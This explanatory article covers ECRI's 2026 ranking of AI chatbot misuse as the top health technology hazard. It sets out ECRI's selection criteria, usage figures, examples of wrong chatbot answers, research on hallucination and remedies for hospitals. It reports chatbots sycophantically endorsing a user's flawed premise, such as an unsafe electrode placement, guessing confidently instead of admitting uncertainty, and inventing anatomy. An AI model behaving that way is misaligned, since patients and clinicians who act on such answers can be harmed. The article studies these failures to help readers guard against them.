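# ECRI's 2026 warning on the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare

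## How chatbot misuse came to head ECRI's 2026 list

ECRI is a US nonprofit that tests medical devices, collects reports of safety problems and advises healthcare organizations. Since 2008 it has published an annual list of the ten health technology hazards its experts think most deserve attention in the year ahead. In January 2026 it put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top, meaning everyday chatbots such as ChatGPT. Clinicians, hospital staff and patients increasingly consult these chatbots on medical matters, although their makers did not design them for healthcare and regulators do not treat them as medical devices.

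A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces answers by predicting which words come next. A general-purpose chatbot is built on an LLM for conversation about any subject and is not designed as a medical product. ECRI's examples are ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok.

ECRI released the list on January 21, 2026, and Gamble (2026) summarized it the same day for the trade site This Week Health in *AI Chatbot Misuse Tops ECRI's 2026 Health Technology Hazard List*. The free executive brief, ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), gives each hazard one page. Only members of ECRI's programs get the full report, which has more detail and step-by-step recommendations. On the brief's chatbot page, ECRI mentions its own testing in a single sentence. The press release, ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health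 technology hazards*, adds some examples of wrong answers, and ECRI's experts said more in a webcast on January 28 and in interviews.

Hospitals are the list's main audience. In a blog post written before the launch, ECRI suggested that they compare the ten hazards with their own risk registers, discuss them in safety committees and raise them with suppliers.

### How ECRI picks ten hazards

ECRI's brief defines "hazard" broadly, to include any fault, design feature or method of use that might put patients or users at risk under certain circumstances. Chatbot misuse falls under method of use, because a nurse can rely on ChatGPT in the wrong way even when it hasn't malfunctioned. The list covers only what ECRI calls generic hazards, meaning risks that come with a type of technology, so the entry does not rank one company's chatbot against another's.

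The process, as ECRI describes it in the brief, starts with nominations. Engineers, scientists, clinicians and patient safety analysts on its staff put topics forward. They draw on incident investigations, tests in ECRI's laboratory, observation of hospitals at work, published research, and conversations with people who use, buy and sell medical technology. They also consider thousands of problem reports, some from a reporting network that ECRI runs and some from facilities that share their data with its patient safety organization. Professionals from ECRI's program areas and affiliates then review the nominations together with external advisors and select ten. In producing the final report, ECRI weighs six criteria:

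- Severity: how likely the hazard is to cause serious injury or death.
- Frequency: how likely the hazard is to occur, and how often it does.
- Breadth: whether many facilities are likely to face it, or whether its consequences could spread to many people.
- Insidiousness: whether the problem is hard to recognize and could set off further errors before anyone notices.
- Public profile: whether the hazard is likely to attract publicity, or already has the attention of the media, regulators or accrediting agencies.
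- Preventability: whether practical steps, including simply raising awareness, could prevent the problem or reduce the risk.

Every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree, and meeting any one of the other five criteria is then enough to justify including it.

So publicity alone could, in principle, put a topic on the list. The list exists to help hospitals decide what to work on, and a hospital that reporters or regulators are watching has one more reason to act. But this means the list isn't a measure of how many injuries each hazard causes. ECRI says the topics are "not necessarily the most frequently reported problems" or those with the worst consequences, and that the selection reflects its judgment about which risks need attention now.

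ECRI ranked chatbot misuse above nine other hazards on its 2026 list: unpreparedness for a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient records, substandard and falsified medical products, recall notices that fail to reach home users of diabetes devices, syringes and tubing connected to the wrong patient lines, underuse of medication safety technology around surgery, deficient cleaning instructions for devices, cybersecurity risks from older devices, technology set-ups that prompt unsafe clinical workflows, and poor water quality in instrument sterilization. ECRI reports that patients have died from misconnected tubing, ranked fifth, after feeding solution went into a vein. In the brief and the press release, it reports no deaths from chatbot advice and gives no count of patients harmed.

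ECRI explains how it chooses topics for the list but not how it ranks the ten, and it publishes no scores or weights. A plausible guess is that chatbots came first mainly because of breadth, insidiousness and public profile. A very large number of people use them, a wrong answer looks much like a right one, and the subject is constantly in the news. Preventability is also easy to argue, since a user can check an answer before acting on it. The case on frequency and severity is weaker, because it rests on examples of bad answers and on reasoning about what would happen if someone followed them.

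Data on AI errors in healthcare are scarce, and there was no central system for tracking wrong outputs or how often they reach patients. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes how ECRI expanded its reporting network in August 2026, seven months after the chatbot ranking, to explicitly include AI errors and near misses. ECRI had also surveyed 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance. Of these, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9% (about eleven people) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Another 35% were unsure.

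The "unsure" group seems the most informative of the three, since it is larger than the group that had noticed an error. But the survey covers hospital AI tools generally, from software that drafts visit notes to decision support in electronic records, so it cannot show how often a private question to ChatGPT leads to a bad outcome. The same limit applies to a later project. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is recruiting US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI medical devices after deployment, which do not include general-purpose chatbots.

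### From AI that hospitals buy to AI that people open

AI had appeared on the list before 2026. In a timeline on its *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* web page, ECRI traces its AI warnings back to 2021, with none among the technology hazards for 2023.

| List | Rank | AI entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 8 | AI for diagnostic imaging may misrepresent certain patient populations |
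| 2022 | 7 | AI-based reconstruction can distort medical images |
| 2024 | 5 | Insufficient governance of AI in medical technologies |
| 2025 | 1 | Risks with AI-enabled health technologies |
| 2026 | 1 | Misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare |

The 2021 and 2022 entries dealt with technical weaknesses in one specialty, medical imaging. In 2024 ECRI focused on institutions instead, arguing that AI had spread through clinical settings faster than the policies and oversight needed to control it. It ranked the problem fifth that year, when the top hazard was the difficulty of using medical devices at home (ECRI, *Challenges with home-use medical devices for patients and caregivers*, 2024).

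A year later, AI ranked first. ECRI's press release, *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*, described AI as reaching nearly every area of care, including diagnosis, documentation and appointment scheduling. It also warned that ancillary systems can have a profound effect on patients even where the law does not regulate them as medical devices. This widened the subject well beyond scanners, but healthcare organizations had still chosen most of the software themselves. ECRI assumed as much in the remedies it offered then. Its webcast on the 2025 entry, *Managing the Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Health Technologies*, covered how to set up an oversight program, assess needs, evaluate what a tool does and monitor its performance over time.

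Staff and patients can use a general-purpose chatbot without the hospital buying it. When a hospital buys an AI system to read scans, it negotiates a contract and at least has a chance to ask whether the system works on its own patients. It has no such chance when a nurse opens ChatGPT on a phone or a patient does so at home, and it may not know that this happened. The trade publication Healthcare Dive described the 2026 entry as a shift of focus to chatbots within a long-standing concern about AI. That seems right, but the shift also takes the problem outside the purchasing process where hospitals have the most control.

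Rob Schluth, who leads ECRI's annual report, remarked in a webinar on how unusual the choice was, since the top hazard is not even a medical device, according to *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* from the Betsy Lehman Center, the Massachusetts patient safety agency. In the same webinar, ECRI's chief executive, the physician Marcus Schabacker, said that chatbot use has become normal and that people stop questioning a tool that seems helpful and definitive. ECRI had included consumer products before. Becker's Hospital Review's *Top 10 health technology hazards for 2021, ranked by ECRI Institute* shows reliance on consumer-grade devices in fifth place, three places above imaging AI.

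ECRI cautions in the brief that most hazards from earlier lists persist after they drop off, so hospital AI had not necessarily become safe by 2026. ECRI also publishes a separate annual list of patient safety concerns, which is easily confused with this one. The use of AI in diagnosis topped that list in 2026.

### Who and what the warning covers

"Misuse" here means relying on a general-purpose chatbot, without adequate checking, for something that can affect patient care. The term doesn't imply ill intent, and using a chatbot is not misuse in itself. ECRI acknowledges in the press release that chatbots can provide valuable assistance. Among the risks, ECRI lists overreliance on unvetted tools and inappropriate delegation of clinical or professional judgment on the page for its January webcast, *The Misuse of AI Chatbots in Healthcare*.

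The warning covers patients, clinicians and other healthcare workers, including those who manage equipment. ECRI also includes questions that do not look medical, such as how to operate a device or which supplies to buy, because a bad answer can still hurt a patient or a member of staff.

The Betsy Lehman Center reports that ECRI deliberately tested only commonly available chatbots and left out products designed for health. The excluded products included ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched that same month, and OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that draws on sources such as *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The choice makes sense for a warning about tools that anyone can open, but it leaves hospitals without an answer on whether the specialized products do better. Specialized products may run on the same technology as the general chatbots. Oracle Clinical Assist, for example, which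 drafts doctors' visit notes, relies on OpenAI's models, according to the OpenAI document that supplied ECRI's main usage figure.

### How many people ask ChatGPT about health

That figure is more than 40 million people a day. It comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published in January 2026, which contains three related numbers:

- More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, which comes to billions of messages a week.
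- Of more than 800 million regular users, one in four asks about healthcare in a given week, or roughly 200 million people.
- More than 40 million people ask about healthcare on a given day.

ECRI cites the daily count in its press release, while Healthcare Dive uses the weekly one. The weekly count is not seven times the daily count, which would be 280 million, presumably because many people come back on several days. All three numbers are worldwide, although OpenAI's document is mainly about Americans.

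These figures measure use, and a good deal of that use has little to do with the danger ECRI describes. For example, OpenAI counts nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, such as comparing plans or disputing a bill, as "healthcare". But the figures leave out Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, so the total for general-purpose chatbots must be higher. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the subject. It published the figures in a document in which it argues for wider use of AI in healthcare and proposes changes to medical device regulation.

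The evidence is weaker for professionals. OpenAI cites outside surveys in which more than two in five US healthcare workers, including 46% of nurses, said they use generative AI at work at least once a week. In an American Medical Association survey, 12% of physicians said they used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Neither result separates general-purpose chatbots from employer-approved tools, so neither shows how often clinicians misuse chatbots in ECRI's sense.

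ECRI expects patients to rely more on chatbots as costs rise and as hospitals and clinics close. OpenAI's data fit that expectation. Seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT in the US take place outside normal clinic hours, and over four weeks in late 2025 users sent more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. OpenAI presents this as a gap in care that its product helps to fill, but the gap worries ECRI because people with no clinician nearby are the least able to have an answer checked.

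## The wrong answers ECRI cited and how they could cause harm

A chatbot's wrong answer can usually injure someone only if a person believes it and acts on it. ECRI therefore explains why LLMs produce false answers and why people accept them.

### Why chatbots err, in ECRI's account

ECRI's brief says LLMs give wrong answers because they predict words without comprehending the information. Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard Report* reports that Christie Bergerson, a device safety analyst at ECRI, called it a big misconception in the January webcast that LLMs understand what they are saying. Word prediction doesn't check sentences against the facts, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

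The result can be a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. ECRI also blames biases in the training data and what it calls a predisposition toward pleasing the user. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. According to Blum, ECRI's staff said in the webcast that LLMs are geared toward keeping users engaged and do not challenge flawed assumptions in a question. This matters in medicine because patients' questions often include a guess. For example, someone who asks which antibiotic will clear up the flu assumes that antibiotics work on flu and needs to be told that they don't.

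A confident tone then makes the error hard to spot. *Chatbots rank as most dangerous healthcare hazard* (Southwick, 2026) quotes Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, comparing a chatbot to an opinionated uncle at the Thanksgiving table. He complains that chatbots don't hedge or mention when there is little data on a question. The comparison slightly understates the problem, because patients don't know a chatbot's track record the way relatives know the uncle's.

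### Whether chatbots are "programmed" to answer

In the press release, ECRI goes further and describes chatbots as "programmed to sound confident and to always provide an answer". Recent research suggests that this behavior comes from incentives in training, whereas ECRI's wording, read literally, means that developers wrote a rule against saying "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the problem has two stages. The first is pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If the model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, it will make some errors for statistical reasons. The dose of a rarely mentioned drug is a plausible example, since "20 mg" and "40 mg" fit equally well in a sentence.

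The second stage is grading. Most tests of LLMs give points for correct answers and nothing for admitting uncertainty, so training a model to score well also trains it to guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. If the test instead deducted three points for each wrong answer, guessing would beat abstaining only when p − 3(1 − p) > 0, where p is the chance of being right, so p would have to exceed 75%. Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored, because adding new hallucination tests would leave the dominant leaderboards unchanged.

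Human ratings add to this effect. During training, people compare answers, and developers use their preferences to adjust the model. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound sure. The paper also notes that WildBench, a test built on real user chats, scores "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor hallucinations, even though it gives some credit for uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer responses that agree with them, which would help explain sycophancy.

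ECRI seems right about the tendency, but "programmed" and "always" overstate it. Kalai and colleagues write only that models "sometimes" guess when uncertain. Evidence also suggests that models could judge better when not to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work in which larger models' stated confidence roughly matched how often they were right on multiple-choice and true/false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, however, describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being correct. Multiple-choice questions also differ greatly from a worried patient's message.

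If the tendency comes from training, developers can reduce it, though they probably can't eliminate it, and it may be much stronger in one chatbot than in another. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also describes a mathematical proof that no LLM can avoid hallucination on every possible input. But that proof covers all conceivable questions, so it is little help in estimating how often a chatbot errs on ordinary medical ones.

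### The electrode over the shoulder blade

ECRI's most detailed public example involves electrosurgery, in which surgeons use an electric current to cut tissue and control bleeding. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Preventing Patient Burns and Skin Tears When Using Electrosurgical Units* (2025) describes the most common form, monopolar electrosurgery. The current flows from a generator to a pencil-shaped instrument, enters the patient at its tip, and passes through the body to a return electrode, an adhesive pad on the skin that connects back to the generator. Many people call this a grounding pad.

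The same current passes through the tip and the pad. It cuts at the tip because the contact area there is tiny. The pad spreads the current over a wide area, so the skin underneath should barely warm up.

ECRI asked a chatbot whether it was acceptable to place the return electrode over the patient's shoulder blade, and the chatbot answered that this placement was appropriate. In the press release, ECRI calls the advice dangerous and says following it would leave the patient at risk of burns.

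ECRI doesn't explain there why the shoulder blade is a poor site for the pad, but its earlier guidance does. In its slides on *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2023* (2023), ECRI recommends clean, dry, unbroken skin over larger muscles, such as those of the thigh or trunk. It advises against bony prominences and anywhere the patient would be lying on the electrode. AORN, the US association of operating room nurses, also rules out bony prominences, weight-bearing surfaces and potential pressure points. The shoulder blade has a ridge of bone close under the skin, and a patient lying face up puts weight on it. A pad over that ridge may not touch the skin evenly. Thin tissue over bone also has less blood flow to carry heat away than a large muscle does.

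Uneven contact matters because heating rises steeply as the contact area shrinks. Current density, J, is the current divided by the area it flows through (J = I/A). The heating in each unit volume of tissue rises with J². *Advances and safe use of energy devices in lung cancer surgery* also gives this relationship. The table shows the effect for a current of 0.5 amperes and a pad of 100 square centimeters.

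| Area in contact | Current density | Heating per unit volume, compared with full contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 cm² | 5 mA/cm² | 1 |
| 50 cm² | 10 mA/cm² | 4 times |
| 25 cm² | 20 mA/cm² | 16 times |

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from ECRI's test. If the current stays the same and spreads evenly over the remaining contact area, a quarter of the original area gives 4 times the current density and 16 times the heating. The heat also builds up for as long as the surgeon keeps the instrument switched on.

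Even so, a badly placed pad usually won't burn anyone. El-Sayed, Saridogan and El-Sayed (2024) report in *Complications of electrosurgery* that such burns have become rare since hospitals widely adopted contact quality monitoring in the 1980s. This system uses a pad split into sections. When part of the pad lifts off, the electrical resistance rises and the generator stops.

The protection has gaps, though. AORN's 2026 guideline update still allows single-foil pads, which are not split in this way, where no alternative exists. The Pennsylvania agency found pad burns among recent incident reports. *Complications associated with monopolar resectoscopic surgery* describes a patient who needed a skin graft after a high-power procedure, even though the generator's monitoring system gave no alarm. High current seems a more likely cause of that injury than a poor pad site. The chatbot's advice would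 therefore lead to a burn only if someone in the operating room followed it, the pad's contact with the skin was poor enough, and the monitoring was missing or failed.

The question is realistic. ECRI ranked misconceptions about electrosurgery eighth on its 2023 list, including the belief that a return electrode can never safely go over a tattoo, piercing or metal orthopedic implant. ECRI warned that this belief could lead staff to place the electrode on a less safe part of the body. A nurse with a heavily tattooed patient might ask a chatbot about the shoulder blade for this reason.

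Published advice on where to place the return electrode conflicts. ECRI considers placement over a tattoo or a metal orthopedic implant safe, but El-Sayed and colleagues still tell surgeons to avoid both. AORN says it found no definitive evidence linking either to burns elsewhere on the body during standard electrosurgery with modern equipment. An LLM trained on published text will have learned all of these positions.

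Experts do not rule out the upper back for every operation. *Full-Thickness Forehead Burn Over Indwelling Titanium Hardware*, a case report, discusses a study of electrical resistance between surgical sites and possible pad sites. For head and neck procedures, the study favored several places on the trunk, including the spine at about shoulder-blade level, and advised against the thigh. It measured how easily current passed through the body, not how well a pad sits on bone, so it does not show that the chatbot was right. But it suggests a good answer would depend on the operation and on how the patient is lying.

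The chatbot may have said yes out of sycophancy, because the question proposed a site and invited agreement. Alternatively, it may have learned from text that mentions the upper back as acceptable. Both explanations are guesses, since ECRI has not published the exact prompt or the full reply.

### Supplies, diagnoses and invented body parts

ECRI's warning also covers questions about equipment, including the electrode question. ECRI reports in the brief that LLMs it tested recommended products, or ways of using them, that could harm patients or staff. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* calls such questions "seemingly innocuous".

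According to Blum, ECRI's experts said that hospital staff may use chatbots for purchasing decisions. This may be the least obvious part of the warning, because a buyer comparing catheters may not think of the question as medical and so may check the answer less carefully. The harm can also spread further, since a hospital may use a bad product on many patients before anyone notices. In its 2023 slides, ECRI said it had received reports, unrelated to chatbots, of cracked tubing, incorrect labels, and needles and catheters that might not be sterile. It warned that defective single-use products can lead to infections, injury or death.

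Bad instructions can hurt staff too. In the same slides, ECRI warns surgeons not to switch on an electrosurgical instrument before its tip touches the patient, because a high voltage can develop and injure the patient or a clinician. ECRI has not said that a chatbot recommended switching it on early, but a clinician who received and followed such advice could be injured.

ECRI's experts also say in the press release that chatbots have made wrong diagnoses, advised tests that patients didn't need, steered users toward poor-quality supplies and even made up parts of the body. ECRI gives no details of these cases and does not say which came from its own tests.

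How a wrong answer causes harm depends on whether a patient or a clinician is using the chatbot. A patient who gets a falsely reassuring diagnosis may stay at home when they need treatment, and no clinician will be able to correct the mistake. A patient generally can't get an unnecessary scan unless a clinician orders it, but a clinician who takes the chatbot's suggestion can order one directly. The patient then faces the cost, possibly radiation, and follow-up procedures if the scan shows something harmless.

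One well-known case fits the description of invented body parts. In a May 2024 paper, Google researchers presented Med-Gemini, a medical AI model, and showed it analyzing brain scans. Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* recounts that the model identified an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood. The brain has no basilar ganglia; it has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. The error went unnoticed for more than a year, until the neurologist Bryan Moore pointed it out to The Verge. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* reports that the term also appeared in a Google blog post, which Google reportedly edited without acknowledgment before calling the error a typo.

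ECRI names no source, so any link between this case and its statement is a guess. Med-Gemini was also a medical model, so it would fall outside ECRI's definition of the hazard, which covers general-purpose chatbots. Still, the case shows that a hallucination can get past expert readers when it differs from the correct term by a few letters.

### Bias in medical answers

ECRI warns in the press release that chatbots can worsen existing health disparities. Biases in the training data can distort how a model interprets information and lead to answers that reinforce stereotypes. In an interview for *Chatbots and bias in medicine* (Southwick, 2026), Schabacker traced part of the problem to past clinical trials, most of which enrolled younger, relatively healthy white men. If a clinician asks about a woman, a child or an older patient, and the chatbot draws on such a trial, the answer may be wrong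 for that patient. Schabacker added that the answer may also confirm the clinician's own bias.

A doctor who reads the same trial faces the same gap in the evidence, but can see from the paper who took part. A chatbot's short answer may leave that out, and a doctor relying on it then has no reason to ask whether the result applies to the patient.

Racial stereotypes are a separate problem because the claims the model repeats are false or unsubstantiated for everyone. Southwick cites a 2023 study by Stanford researchers, who found that every LLM they tested sometimes promoted race-based medicine or repeated unsubstantiated claims about race. This supports ECRI's concern, but the models of 2023 are several generations old, so the study doesn't show how often current chatbots make such errors. In a separate 2026 report on patient safety, ECRI also warned about diagnostic AI more generally, saying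 that biased training data can lead to incorrect diagnoses, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List*.

### What ECRI has not published

In the brief and the press release, ECRI does not say which chatbot gave the electrode answer or any other wrong answer, and it gives no model versions or exact prompts. The Betsy Lehman Center names ChatGPT, Claude and Grok among the chatbots ECRI tested but does not match any of them to an error. Developers update these products often, so without a version and a prompt, nobody outside ECRI can repeat the test or find out whether a newer model still fails it.

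ECRI's policy of covering only generic hazards may explain the missing names. But it doesn't explain the most important omissions, the number of questions ECRI asked and the share of answers that were wrong, because ECRI could publish both without naming any company. A rate of one dangerous answer in ten questions would be alarming and would call for a different response than one in ten thousand, and the electrode example is compatible with either rate.

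ECRI may have said more in the members' report or in the webcast. On the webcast's registration page, it promised real-world examples of chatbot failures.

The public documents also do not describe a confirmed injury. ECRI has been requesting reports of AI errors since August 2026, and these could eventually link a specific wrong answer to an injury. They are more likely to do so for software that a hospital runs itself, because a patient who follows bad advice at home may never mention the chatbot to a doctor.

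## What ECRI told users and hospitals to do

ECRI's public advice on chatbots is short and spread across the brief, the press release, the January webcast and interviews. In most of it, ECRI asks individual users to check a chatbot's answers, and in the rest it asks healthcare organizations to oversee how their staff use AI.

### Checking an answer before acting on it

In the press release, ECRI advises patients, clinicians and other users to learn the limits of chatbots and always verify their answers with a knowledgeable source. ECRI adds in the brief that a chatbot's output should never replace qualified medical advice or professional judgment. According to Blum, the webcast speakers considered chatbots helpful for brainstorming, getting background and explaining complex topics, as long as users verify the information and consult a human expert before acting on it. The Betsy Lehman Center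 summarizes the advice as using chatbots "as educational resources more than decision-making aids".

Suppose a nurse doesn't recognize an alarm code on an infusion pump and asks ChatGPT, which explains the code and lists steps to clear it. Under ECRI's advice, the nurse would check that answer against the manufacturer's instructions or with the hospital's equipment technicians before touching the pump. Checking works well for this sort of question because an authoritative answer exists and takes a minute to read.

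But the technicians may have gone home, the instructions may be hard to find, and the patient may need the drug now. The nurse may also see no reason to check. An explanation that applies to another manufacturer's pump looks just like a correct one, as the advice about the shoulder-blade electrode did. Asking about an alarm also hardly feels like making a medical decision.

Suppose a patient has a sore, swollen calf two days after a long flight and asks a chatbot whether it is a pulled muscle. It could be, but it could also be a blood clot, which can kill if it travels to the lungs. If the chatbot agrees that a strain is likely, the patient has no manual to check that answer against. The knowledgeable source is a clinician, who may be hard to reach on a Sunday evening.

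ECRI's distinction between learning and deciding helps a little here. A user who asks "Which causes of calf pain need urgent care?" wants background information, and a good answer would mention clots, while a user who asks "Is this a strain?" wants the chatbot to decide. But people use background information to make decisions, so someone who reads that calf pain often comes from a muscle may stay at home without asking for a diagnosis. They also have no motive to check an answer that reassures them.

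The advice to "always verify" would be enough for patients if they followed it. But patients who call a doctor after every answer save little time by using a chatbot, and others have no doctor to call. A more workable rule might be to check any answer that would change what someone does, especially one that leads a person with a worrying symptom to do nothing.

Who checks the chatbot's answer also matters. In his interview with Southwick, Schabacker said that an intern won't reach the same conclusion as a doctor with 20 years' experience, even from the same notes and test results. So an inexperienced colleague may miss a chatbot's mistakes, and asking a colleague may add almost no protection if they look up the answer on another chatbot.

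### Asking several chatbots

Schabacker nevertheless suggested in the same interview that comparing chatbots could be useful. He said that similar answers from three chatbots would not guarantee a correct one, but that differing answers are "definitely an indication that you're on the wrong track."

The comparison helps less if the chatbots make the same mistakes. If three chatbots each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the questions, or 0.1%. If they all get the same questions wrong, all three are wrong on 10%, and asking the second and third adds nothing. The middle row of the table assumes that 2% of questions mislead all three and that their other errors are independent.

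| How the errors relate | All three wrong | All three agree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.1% | 73% | 0.14% |
| Partly shared | 2.1% | 78% | 2.6% |
| Completely shared | 10% | 100% | 10% |

These figures are illustrative, and ECRI has published no data on how often chatbots fail together. Some shared errors seem likely, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Pasting the same leading question into three chatbots also encourages all three to give the answer it suggests. Even when only a fifth of each chatbot's errors are shared, as in the middle row, an agreed answer is wrong about 19 times as often as when their errors are independent.

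Disagreement is more informative, but it doesn't mean the user is "definitely" on the wrong track. If three chatbots are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 27% of questions, and in nine out of ten of those cases only one of them is wrong. When the other two don't both agree with the first, the chance that the first answer was wrong rises from 10% to about 37%. That is reason enough to stop and find a better source, but not to take a majority vote, since the two that agree may share a misconception.

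The method costs time as well. A nurse who has time to question three chatbots often has time to open the manual.

### Committees, training and audits

In its press release, ECRI recommends that health systems set up AI governance committees, train clinicians on AI, and regularly audit how AI tools perform. The release doesn't cover how to apply these measures to a chatbot that the hospital never bought.

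A healthcare organization's AI governance committee decides which AI tools staff may use, for what purposes, and how to monitor them. For general-purpose chatbots, the most useful thing it could produce is probably a short list of permitted and forbidden uses. The list might let staff use a chatbot to draft a training handout but forbid them to use one to calculate a dose or to enter a patient's details. ECRI's webcast page includes privacy vulnerabilities among the risks. In its blog post on using the hazards list, ECRI also suggests that leaders ask whether their organization oversees how AI may influence patient care, which a committee that reviews only purchases would do only in part.

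Training could explain why a fluent answer may be false and give staff practice in catching errors. The press release mentions training only for clinicians, so a hospital that followed it literally would leave out purchasing staff, whom the warning also covers. Staff training also doesn't reach patients at home, but clinicians could at least ask them whether they have consulted a chatbot and what they did as a result.

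Audits are the hardest of these measures to apply. To audit a tool, a hospital needs a record of the questions and answers, someone who can judge which answers were wrong, and the version of the software that produced them. It can require these records in the contract when it buys a product. When a nurse uses ChatGPT on a personal phone, the hospital has no record of the exchange, so it can't calculate an error rate. Blocking chatbot websites on the hospital network wouldn't prevent staff from using them over mobile data.

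A hospital could instead test the popular chatbots every few months on a fixed set of questions and tell staff which questions they get wrong. This would be worth doing for common equipment. But the test would cover only the hospital's own questions and wording, and the results may be out of date a week later if a developer updates the model. It would also not show what staff ask or whether they believe the answers.

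Hospitals also need to audit human review. In November 2026, according to Health Data Management, Schabacker questioned how much protection a nominal human review provides. His example was an X-ray that a clinician reads with AI assistance. A hospital can require the clinician to look at the image, but if the clinician only glances at it, the hospital doesn't know how often reviewers catch serious errors. This doubt applies even more strongly to ECRI's advice to keep a human in the loop with chatbots, because usually nobody records whether anyone checked the answer.

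### The March 2026 recommendations on AI in diagnosis

ECRI gave more detailed advice on a related subject in its March 2026 report on patient safety concerns, in which it ranked the "AI diagnostic dilemma" first. According to ECRI's announcement, *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*, this concern covers AI in clinical diagnosis broadly, including tools that healthcare organizations adopt to interpret symptoms and clinical data. ECRI prepared the report with its affiliate, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. The full report is in Tahoe Forest Hospital's *2026-05-27 Board Quality Committee Meeting* (2026), the meeting papers of a California hospital committee that had the report on its agenda.

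The report contains 14 recommendations on AI in diagnosis, in four groups.

| Group | What ECRI recommends |
| --- | --- |
| Culture, leadership and governance | Write policies with clear roles. Train staff in proper use and limitations. Require staff to document when they used AI in a diagnosis and how it affected the process. Evaluate how usable the tools are. Weigh the business case against the cost of preventable harm. |
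| Patients and family caregivers | Disclose AI use and obtain informed consent, with a way to opt out, before using generative AI in a diagnosis or uploading patient information. Take time to address patients' concerns. |
| Workforce safety and well-being | Assess how a tool fits into clinical work before introducing it. Monitor staff satisfaction. Encourage staff to speak up about problems, and investigate them. |
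| Learning system | Stress that AI is a tool and that clinicians should defer to their own judgment and seek second opinions when in doubt. Keep health equity in view at every stage. Train staff to identify and report AI incidents, investigate these, and work with manufacturers and developers to prevent more. Teach critical thinking and assess it regularly. |

Some of this advice also applies to general-purpose chatbots. The documentation rule may be the most valuable part, because a doctor who notes that a chatbot suggested a diagnosis leaves a record the hospital can examine later. That would ease the audit problem, although it relies on busy people reporting their own phone use. The consent rule applies too, since ChatGPT is an AI system and staff may upload patient information to it. Assessing a tool before introducing it is harder when staff have introduced it themselves.

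ECRI emphasizes critical thinking because it is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to favor a computer's recommendation over one's own judgment. It also warns in the report that clinicians who rely on AI may lose diagnostic skills, and that trainees may never acquire them. If that happens, the advice to verify will become harder to follow, because the experts who are supposed to catch errors will be less able to do so.

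### Reporting errors and monitoring devices

Hospitals can learn from AI errors only if someone recognizes and reports them. In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI errors. The network is free and confidential and has existed since 1972. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. On its reporting page, *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, ECRI promises to notify the manufacturer and encourage a correction if it believes a specific device hazard exists.

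The network seems to accept reports about general-purpose chatbots, at least from professionals. In its August announcement, ECRI asks healthcare providers, health systems and clinicians to report any incident in which an AI-enabled tool may have contributed to an error, and it mentions "personal chatbots" among the AI now in use. A nurse could report bad advice from ChatGPT, though the words "clinical AI" on the reporting page might suggest that ChatGPT doesn't count. ECRI doesn't invite reports in the announcement from patients who followed bad advice at home.

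Staff may also not report chatbot errors. TechTarget reports that ECRI blames the underreporting of safety events in general on overly complex reporting systems and the lack of a "just culture", in which people feel safe admitting what went wrong. If a hospital bans chatbots, a nurse who used one and got a dangerous answer has to admit breaking the rules to report it. A policy that permits some uses and protects people who report errors would probably lead to more reports, but also to more chatbot use.

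ECRI's project on evaluating AI medical devices after deployment would cover ChatGPT only if regulators started to treat general-purpose chatbots as devices. Health Data Management reports that Schabacker told a health technology conference in Las Vegas in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had given ECRI a contract for the work. He gave no timetable or contract value.

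At the same event, he said that suppliers should disclose the data behind a device in something like a nutrition label, and that hospitals should decide in advance who has the authority to intervene when a tool goes wrong. A hospital can't demand such a label for the chatbot on a nurse's phone or take the chatbot offline.

### Why careful users may not be enough

ECRI argues in the brief that an engineering solution that eliminates a hazard is always preferable to training, which can only warn people about it, but its chatbot advice doesn't satisfy this principle.

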